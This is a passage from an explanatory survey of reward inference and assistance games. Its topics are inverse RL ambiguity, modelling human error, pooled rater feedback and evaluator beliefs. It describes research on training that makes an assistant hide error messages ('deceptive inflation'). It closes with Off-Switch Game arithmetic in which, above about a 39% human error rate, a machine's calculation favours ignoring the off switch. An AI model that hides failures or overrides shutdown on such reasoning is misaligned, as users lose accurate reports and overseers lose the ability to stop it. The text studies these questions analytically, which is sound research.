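Because the machine is uncertain about its reward, it can sometimes do better by asking the person a question. Suppose a robot is about to fetch a drink for the person at the fork. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts the person. Asking and then fetching the right drink is worth 0.9. After one left turn with β = 1, the robot is 88 per cent sure the person wants coffee, so guessing is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and it should ask. After two left turns,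 it is 98 per cent sure, so guessing is worth 0.96 and it should fetch the coffee without asking.

The person also has a reason to behave differently when a robot is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person who makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this kind of behaviour would infer that the person preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person would lose 0.02 on their own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

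People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose an action for what it teaches, even when another action would be better in itself. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they don't do this. In simulations of a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot made significantly better decisions after demonstrations designed to teach it than after ones that simply earned the most reward. The robot did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was moderately reliable at choosing good actions. It learned nothing if it treated the behaviour as random, and if it treated the behaviour as perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions for which it predicted the same path.

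### An assistant that doesn't know what it is building

Early assistance games had few possible goals, because the calculations quickly become too large as goals are added. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant each gain 1 point for every correct change to a block and lose 1 point for every incorrect one.

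A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the best version of the standard method built 7 per cent.

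The assistant needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Two chose their actions to maximise reward, one of them approximately following the Boltzmann formula. Both predicted real people's actions poorly. They completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent. The assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions, and it completed 26 per cent. The usual assumption about the planner was therefore poor even in a simple game with a clear goal, and a small amount of data on real behaviour made the predictions much better.

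In the final study, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had made the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. Jeon and colleagues describe this kind of inference, although AssistanceZero learned it through training, without an explicit formula for corrections.

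The study is small, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by the full method of learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to the game. The researchers also gave the participants an exact plan to follow. The assistant had to discover what was on the plan, but it never had to help someone who was still deciding what kind of house they wanted.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then benefit from asking about unclear requests, whereas the usual training rewards it for a single reply that looks good. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would know what the task was. But the chatbot would learn to help a simulated user, and in Minecraft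 the assistant's usefulness depended heavily on which simulated person it trained with.

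## Why does behaviour not settle what people want?

To infer what people want, a machine needs an assumption about how they choose, and the usual assumption predicted people badly even in Minecraft. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2017 that a machine cannot learn both what people want and how they choose just by observing behaviour, however much it observes. Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity that remains even when the machine knows exactly how the person chooses.

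### Coffee or left turns

Someone who turns left at the fork and buys a coffee may want coffee, or may enjoy turning left. Suppose coffee is worth 2 units to this person and the turn is worth nothing. A reward function that gives 2 units for the turn and nothing for the coffee predicts the same behaviour.

The same trick works for any reward function R. Let h be any function that gives a number to each situation. The new reward function

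R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as R. Here action a takes the person from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the weight the person gives to a reward that comes one step later. The formula adds h on the way into a situation and takes it back on the way out, so it changes when the reward arrives but not which plan is best. In the example, γ is 1, and h is 2 at the coffee shop and 0 elsewhere.

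If people choose by the Boltzmann rule, a machine can always fit their behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But this trivial solution describes somebody who likes every step for its own sake.

If the shops swap premises, the two explanations of the walk predict different behaviour. Someone who wants coffee will now turn right, while someone who enjoys left turns will still turn left. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function, apart from a constant that affects no choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a machine can often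 predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the reward function this precisely. If the machine can choose the environments itself, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the precision required, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Researchers who can't change the situation in which people choose have to assume something about what those people want or believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted only to win the game, and then inferred what the players believed about where to serve. If such an assumption is wrong, the model may still fit all the recorded behaviour and fail only when conditions change.

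### Three explanations of one turn

All these results assume that the machine knows the person's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the case where it doesn't. At least three explanations fit a person who always goes to the coffee shop at the fork.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot should fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Always picks the best option | Coffee |
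| Tea | Always picks the worst option | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to the coffee shop out of habit | Either |

Random lapses don't separate the first two. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A coffee drinker with β = 1 turns left with probability 0.88, and so does a tea drinker with β = −1, who chooses worse options more often than better ones.

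Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

More observation can't help, because the proof already assumes the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. If the shops swap premises, the coffee drinker turns right, and so does the tea drinker who always picks the worst option. The swap would rule out a habit of turning left, but not a habit of walking to wherever the coffee is. The three remaining explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so no experiment on the person's behaviour can distinguish them.

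A cautious machine can't avoid the problem either. A machine's regret is the reward a person loses because the machine didn't do what was best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

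When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the tea drinker who always picks the worst option, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. They measure complexity as Ruffini does, by the length of the shortest program, which here has to describe both the planner and the reward function.

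Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are only a few lines longer than that program:

- The person wants nothing and follows the behaviour as a fixed habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
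- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

If people always want what they choose, nobody ever makes a mistake. A smart pantry that kept ordering large bags of crisps treated its owner much this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of the distortion for each product and each person. This part of the argument is a conjecture. A critic could reply that if the brain works out actions from separate goals, a program that does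 the same may be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. But the absurd explanations could reuse that program and be only a few lines longer, so simplicity would barely favour the true explanation.

The result about reversed wants doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of the true explanation's reward function and have the planner minimise instead of maximise, the new program produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as long as the old one. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

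One could avoid this problem by inventing a programming language in which the true explanation is very short, but the inventor would already need to know that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length made no difference.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

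One such assumption, that people don't systematically defeat their own purposes, rules out the perverse tea drinker, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Ordinary mistakes are much harder to identify. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, as people often do, or may not have cared much about the deadline. Both explanations are reasonable, but an assistant should insist on an earlier start only in the first case.

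One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer each other's wants from behaviour all the time. They share a psychology and often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so those observers must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. A developer who builds these assumptions into a machine supplies information that behaviour alone does not provide. People also share these assumptions only partly. A comparison of American and Indian participants found systematic differences in how they explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

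*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic version called resource rationality, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This makes the perverse tea drinker implausible, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. It also gives more weight to choices people make after long deliberation. The paper suggests that resource rationality may avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve. It probably does in many cases, but only by adding a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had already warned that it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

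Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem either, because speech is also behaviour. Someone perverse enough to walk to the wrong shop every time could be just as perverse when answering questions, so the machine has to assume that people are mostly sincere and know what they want. That is much safer than assuming that they always choose well. If the student says "I thought two weeks would be enough", the machine can conclude that they misjudged the time, which it could not conclude from the missed deadline alone. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases. The machine therefore also needs a way to judge when their answers are reliable.

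Looking inside a person's head would not remove the need for assumptions either. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she stays in even though Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She may think her cards will probably win, and want the money. Or she may think from Bob's confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. Someone who could read the program in her head would still have to decide which variable represented her chance of winning, because a brain's variables have no labels. They could tell which explanation was right only if they had labelled that variable correctly.

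Language models may now be the most practical source of normative assumptions. They learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe what others wanted and where they went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the rough meaning of many value-laden words, such as "helpful". A model can probably predict that most people would blame the missed deadline on poor planning, without anyone writing that rule down. But the assumption then comes from the people who wrote the text, and the model is likely to reproduce any blind spot they shared. The developer also still has to decide that what people usually call a mistake should count as one.

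### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn how people choose, instead of relying on a fixed assumption about it. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were overconfident about risks. The researchers used a neural network to model how a demonstrator plans, and adjusted both the network and the estimated rewards to fit the behaviour. They then measured how much of the possible reward a machine would earn by pursuing the rewards it had inferred.

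| What the machine started from | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators choose optimally | 67% |
| Demonstrators follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Demonstrators are close to optimal, and the network learns the rest | 86% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 other tasks | 90% |
| No such assumption or information | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the demonstrators were in fact optimal, the network that started without any assumption best predicted their moves on new grids, getting 72 per cent right compared with 64 per cent for the network that started close to optimal. Yet the rewards it had inferred were almost worthless, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the wrong network.

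Learning the demonstrators' mistakes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but neural networks of the time planned imprecisely. When the demonstrators were optimal, an exact calculation that correctly assumed they were optimal earned 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners earned between 87 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

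Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed that weakness by not modelling the planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' grids for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, the network was given demonstrations in which an arm only reached towards a target and never picked up the object. A robot trained on the rewards the network inferred covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the arm made no progress. The network also handled consistent errors well, such as reaching for the mirror image of the goal, because it had learned from the labelled examples to reverse them.

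The labels therefore replace a normative assumption but, like the labels for Doering and colleagues' simulated pedestrians, they don't exist for real people. The method also requires people to behave in use as they did in the training examples, which people who are still learning would not do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from somebody whose behaviour improves over time. It still needs an assumption, though a weaker one than that the person is always roughly optimal.

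### When many people's answers are pooled

Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters to train one set of scores for a chatbot that serves many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, such as who made it. Its example is a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money.

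Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, the usual training method ranks answers by Borda count, a score taken from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Suppose 100 people ask how to lose weight quickly, and ten of them have an eating disorder that a strict fasting plan would make much worse.

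| Answer | Value to each of the 90 | Value to each of the 10 | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict fasting plan | 3 | −50 | −2.3 | 0.90 |
| Advice on gradual weight loss | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The fasting plan gets the highest score because 90 people prefer it to either alternative. Everyone prefers the gradual advice to the refusal, but only one in ten prefers it to the fasting plan, so its score is 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1. Training would favour the fasting plan even though it is the worst answer on average.

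More comparisons would not fix this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If the harm were −5 instead of −50, every comparison would come out the same, but the fasting plan would have the highest average value, at 2.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. They also note that people can gain by lying under Borda counting. Someone who likes the gradual advice best and the fasting plan second can help the gradual advice by claiming to like the fasting plan least.

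Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that people disagree or were applying different standards. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a model trained in the ordinary way scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a model to estimate ranges and ranked replies by the bottom of their range, this fell to 13 per cent. That model's accuracy at recognising helpful replies was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

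This method can flag the fasting plan as controversial, but it can't show whether the harm is −5 or −50. Ranking by the bottom of the range gives a lot of weight to whoever objects most. That protects people with an eating disorder, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. How much weight a minority should get is another normative assumption, about fairness between people.

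### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. People's preferences come from reasons and values that a list of their choices leaves out. Someone who takes the train instead of flying may care about the climate or may be afraid of planes, but only concern for the climate would lead them to object to a long drive in a petrol car. People also can't rank some options. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may have no preference between them, without regarding them as equal. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number and so must either rank one higher or treat them as equal.

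They also think that developers misdescribe their own methods. A rater who compares two replies is usually judging whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not reporting a personal wish. The comparisons are evidence about a standard, which is the real target.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others directly. In the weight-loss example, a rule against dangerous fasting plans would protect the ten people however many raters liked the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that copyright holders could have a veto over stories that copy protected work, even if most users would enjoy them.

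A defender of preferences can reply that such rules need a justification, and that the best one is that people would prefer them if they understood the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that someone could justify the copyright veto this way. This is a good reply to their claim that preferences are the wrong foundation, but it doesn't justify pooling comparisons. Even if informed preferences are what ultimately matters, an agreed rule may satisfy them better than a vote among raters who don't know who will be harmed.

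People may also fail to agree on any standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can use its own standard where a system has little effect on outsiders. Where a system could do serious harm, they hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety rules, which should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. They also suggest using standards that people *would* agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea. Working out what everybody affected would accept takes too much effort for most decisions, so the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations that take less effort and suit the situation.

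This makes the proposal more practical but brings back part of the original problem. Nobody can observe an agreement that never took place, so a machine that predicts one needs assumptions about what people would accept and which of their objections are reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant following negotiated standards still has to learn each user's preferences. To do that, it has to decide which of the user's choices were mistakes.

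## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

No simple assumption about how people choose is exactly right, but some errors do little harm. Suppose a coffee drinker at the fork is so unreliable (β = 0.2) that they turn left only 60 per cent of the time, but the machine assumes β = 1. After watching many visits, the machine infers that they value coffee 0.4 units more than tea, when the real difference is 2. It underestimates the preference but still fetches coffee. Other errors, some of them tiny, can lead a machine to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

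### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard assumptions about human behaviour tolerate when a machine has unlimited data. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best plan for a person as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. If it also has to rank the other plans correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the parameter for how reliably the person chooses better actions. A machine that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no error.

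Consistent mistakes violate the condition for finding the best plan. Someone who opens a bag of crisps every evening and regrets it takes the worse action most of the time, so the machine will infer that they want crisps.

None of the standard assumptions is robust to an error about what people's actions lead to, or about γ, the weight people give to a reward that comes one step later. Estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so a developer is unlikely to pick exactly the right γ. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong value would lead to only slightly wrong conclusions, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed.

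The later paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all plans the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The distance between the inferred reward function and the person's own can be about 0.5 no matter how close the assumed γ is to the true one.

Suppose someone can go straight home or stop at a gym on the way, and their behaviour shows that stopping is worth 1 unit more to them. Their true discount factor γ is 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.89. It could explain the behaviour by a reward of 1 on arriving at the gym and nothing afterwards. It could equally infer a reward of 179 on arriving and a penalty of 200 one step later, since 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. If the machine then used the second explanation to plan for this person with the correct γ, it would value the stop at 179 − 0.90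 × 200 = −1 and send them straight home.

The advice is wrong only because the inferred pleasure and cost are so much larger than the stop's net value of 1 unit. With a pleasure of 9.9 and a cost of 10, the same error in γ would change that value from 1 to 0.9. Skalse and Abate accept that a designer might avoid the problem by excluding extreme reward functions, but the designer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them.

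Mistakes about the consequences of actions have a similar effect. In one of their examples, each attempt to step right on a slippery floor moves a person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. On a dry floor, it always moves them straight right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a slippery floor both average 1 per attempt, so they produce the same behaviour, but on a dry floor the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it. If the machine models a dry floor as slippery, it could infer from somebody stepping right that they dislike moving straight right.

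### When the damage stays in proportion

These are worst cases. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether such cases are likely to occur, and began by constructing an even more extreme one. Suppose a driver can turn the wheel to any angle, and a machine has recorded some of the turns. Hong and colleagues prove that there is always a possible driver who behaves almost exactly as the machine assumes, and for whom the recorded turns are the most likely ones. Yet the machine is badly wrong about what this driver wants. They construct the driver by changing the probabilities of turns only in a tiny range around each recorded angle. This hardly affects how the driver behaves overall, but completely changes what the recorded turns are evidence of. A real driver is very unlikely to have biases at exactly the angles that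 a machine happened to record.

Their main result is more encouraging. Let θ be the numbers that describe what the person wants and θ̃ the machine's estimate of them. Under certain conditions,

average of |θ̃ − θ|² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones. If a person turns left 88 per cent of the time, D is 0.02 when the machine's assumed figure is 80 per cent and 0.33 when it is 50 per cent. The number c is larger when similar wants lead to more sharply different choices. The limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to D, so cutting D to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error.

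The main condition is that once an action starts to become less likely as some reward increases, further increases must not make it more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, but many of the biases they simulated satisfied it.

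The researchers also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed near-perfect play put the pad in the wrong place. As they moved the machine's assumption closer to how people really played, its estimate became steadily more accurate.

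The two pairs of results are compatible. In Lunar Lander, the machine had to find a single number, and Hong and colleagues assume throughout that only one set of wants fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that several usually do, as in the gym example. They add that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank plans in opposite orders. A reward function that scores coffee 0.02 above tea is close to one that scores tea 0.02 above coffee, but the two lead to different drinks.

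The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. For a person with γ = 0.89 and a machine that assumes 0.90, Hong and colleagues' formula limits D to 3.6 when there are two actions and rewards of at most 1. That is about ten times the value of D for the machine that expected a left turn half the time. Better models of people should therefore help when a developer has narrowed people's possible wants down to a few. A neural network that scores chatbot replies can represent far more possibilities, and nobody can easily check whether it meets the conditions.

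### What people's mistakes reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. In one simulation, a driver must merge between two other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally.

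The simulation had four possible sets of preferences, so a machine could learn at most 2 bits about which set the driver had. If it knew how far ahead the driver planned, it learned roughly 1 bit from a driver who looked three steps ahead and less than 0.01 bits from one who looked seven steps ahead.

Random errors can be informative too. A coffee drinker who never makes a mistake turns left every time, whether they slightly prefer coffee or love it. With β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.4 units more than tea turns left 60 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 2 units more does so 88 per cent of the time. The error rate therefore shows how strong the preference is, provided that the machine has the correct value of β.

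This advantage depends on modelling the mistakes correctly. When Chan and colleagues had a machine treat systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, the machine infers that the two are worth about the same.

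The model didn't have to be exact, however. In many cases the machine did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it was given the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, but the wrong degree. This suggests that a developer should first find out which mistakes people make in a particular setting before trying to measure them precisely. The evidence comes entirely from simulated people, whose true wants the researchers knew.

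### Rewarding what looks good

In the cases so far, people knew what they were choosing, but someone who rates an AI system's work may not know what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of the system's behaviour. In its model, the evaluator uses what they see to judge what might have happened, then gives a rating based on the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Ordinary training treats the rating as if the evaluator had seen everything.

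One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, not trying is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation and hiding a failure both leave a blank log. A trusting user who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, while a wary user thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

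| What the assistant does | Real average value | How it looks to the trusting user | How it looks to the wary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Feedback from the trusting user trains the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, training would favour showing errors only if the user thought a hidden failure was more than 80 per cent likely.

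A wary user can cause a different problem. If a successful installation normally produces no message, the user may suspect that silence means the assistant did nothing. Training may then favour long logs that the user doesn't want to read, because they show that the work was done. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that when what evaluators see depends only on what happened, any behaviour produced by training that is worse than the best possible must involve at least one of the two. Their definition of deception requires only that training favours behaviour that makes people overestimate the results, whether or not the assistant intends this.

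### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A developer could try to correct the ratings by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the model specifies that the trusting user gives a hidden failure a 20 per cent chance, and that skipping the installation is worth 0. The machine can then calculate that a hidden failure is worth −5, because the blank log's score of −1 is 20 per cent of −5. The assistant should therefore show errors.

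If the machine doesn't know what skipping is worth, it must infer two unknown values from one score. Values of −2.5 for skipping and +5 for a hidden failure would also give a score of −1, because 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 5 = −1. A machine that inferred these values would go back to hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can remain even when the machine has unlimited feedback and knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

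The researchers tested the correction on four versions of their software examples, using simulated evaluators. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback left the answer ambiguous.

It is also unrealistic to expect a person to hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. In the software example, these might be "the program works", "something is broken" and "the assistant concealed a failure". The value of an outcome is the sum of the features it contains, each weighted by how much the person likes or dislikes it. Skipping the installation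 contains none of these features, so its value is 0, which removes the ambiguity.

The machine can then work out the remaining values. A success message scores 6 and an error message scores −4, so a working program is worth 6 and something broken is worth −4. The trusting user who sees a blank log believes there is a 20 per cent chance that something is broken and that the assistant concealed it. If w is the value of concealment, then 0.2 × (−4) + 0.2 × w = −1, which gives w = −1. A hidden failure has both features, so it is worth −5, although no user ever knowingly rated one.

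For this to work, the machine must know three things about the situation:

- which features the evaluator cares about
- how much of each feature every possible behaviour really contains
- how much of each feature the evaluator believes is present, for everything they might see

The evaluator's beliefs must also be varied enough. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every behaviour if each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw. A user who never suspected concealment would fail this condition. They would score a blank log 0, so the machine would learn nothing about how much they would mind a hidden failure.

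The second requirement is hardest to meet when people most need help. If an evaluator can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct, the machine must be able to determine whether it is, and must have learned to do so from something other than the evaluator's ratings.

An error about the evaluator's beliefs can also bring back the original problem. If the machine assumes that the trusting user suspects a hidden failure half the time, it will value a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4. It will then hide errors, even though its developer modelled the user's beliefs to prevent that. With these numbers, any estimate above 25 per cent makes a hidden failure look better than a visible one. Lang and colleagues proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, but even those can change which option ranks highest.

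Lang and Forré therefore look for conditions under which an inexact model is good enough. They show that the machine can use its own features if these can be suitably translated into the evaluator's. They propose building such a model from a large AI model's internal activity, which may already contain something close to the features people use. The proposal is theoretical, and Qian and colleagues' false-belief tests suggest that language models may not yet track beliefs well enough.

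### When people misjudge what a machine knows

People can also be wrong about the machine. A teacher who wrongly thinks a pupil has understood will stop explaining too soon. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that models what its teacher thinks it knows. Psychologists call beliefs about another person's beliefs a second-order theory of mind.

In the study, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as "red on one side, blue on the other, green on either". The teacher placed cards one at a time, and the learner replied with what it had understood. Teachers often keep showing cards that fit the rule and neglect those that would eliminate other possibilities. When the learner's model detected a pattern like this, the learner told the teacher what they seemed to be trying to teach and which alternative it still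 considered possible.

Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 participants, each of whom taught three learners. One learner had a second-order model, which represented the teacher's beliefs. The other two had no such model, but sometimes gave two statements at once so that they didn't simply provide less information. After two-statement replies, participants chose significantly more informative cards for the learner with the second-order model. They also rated its feedback as more useful, averaging 3.6, compared with 3.1 for each of the others.

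The sessions weren't significantly shorter, and participants were no more confident that they understood what the learner knew. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught better without noticing. The game was simple, and the researchers had built in two biases. Their evidence that the learner could identify the right model of its teacher comes only from simulations, where they knew the teacher's biases. The study shows that the feedback helped people teach, but not that the learner was right about what those people believed.

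### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

If a machine's model of a person may be wrong, one safeguard is to let the person stop the machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a machine that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to allow this. The paper analyses a small assistance game in which the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

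Suppose the action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the person always knows which case it is, they allow the action when it would help and stop it when it would harm, so deferring to them is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The machine gains 1.8 by letting the person switch it off, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

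Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Deferring is then worth

2.8 × (1 − e) − 1.8 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

Deferring to the person is worth 1.88 at an error rate of 20 per cent. At 40 per cent it is worth 0.96, slightly less than acting at once. The two are equal at about 39 per cent, and above that rate ignoring the switch has the higher expected value by the machine's calculation. If a person who errs 40 per cent of the time tells the machine to stop, it still calculates a 61 per cent chance that the action is good, which makes acting worth 0.09.

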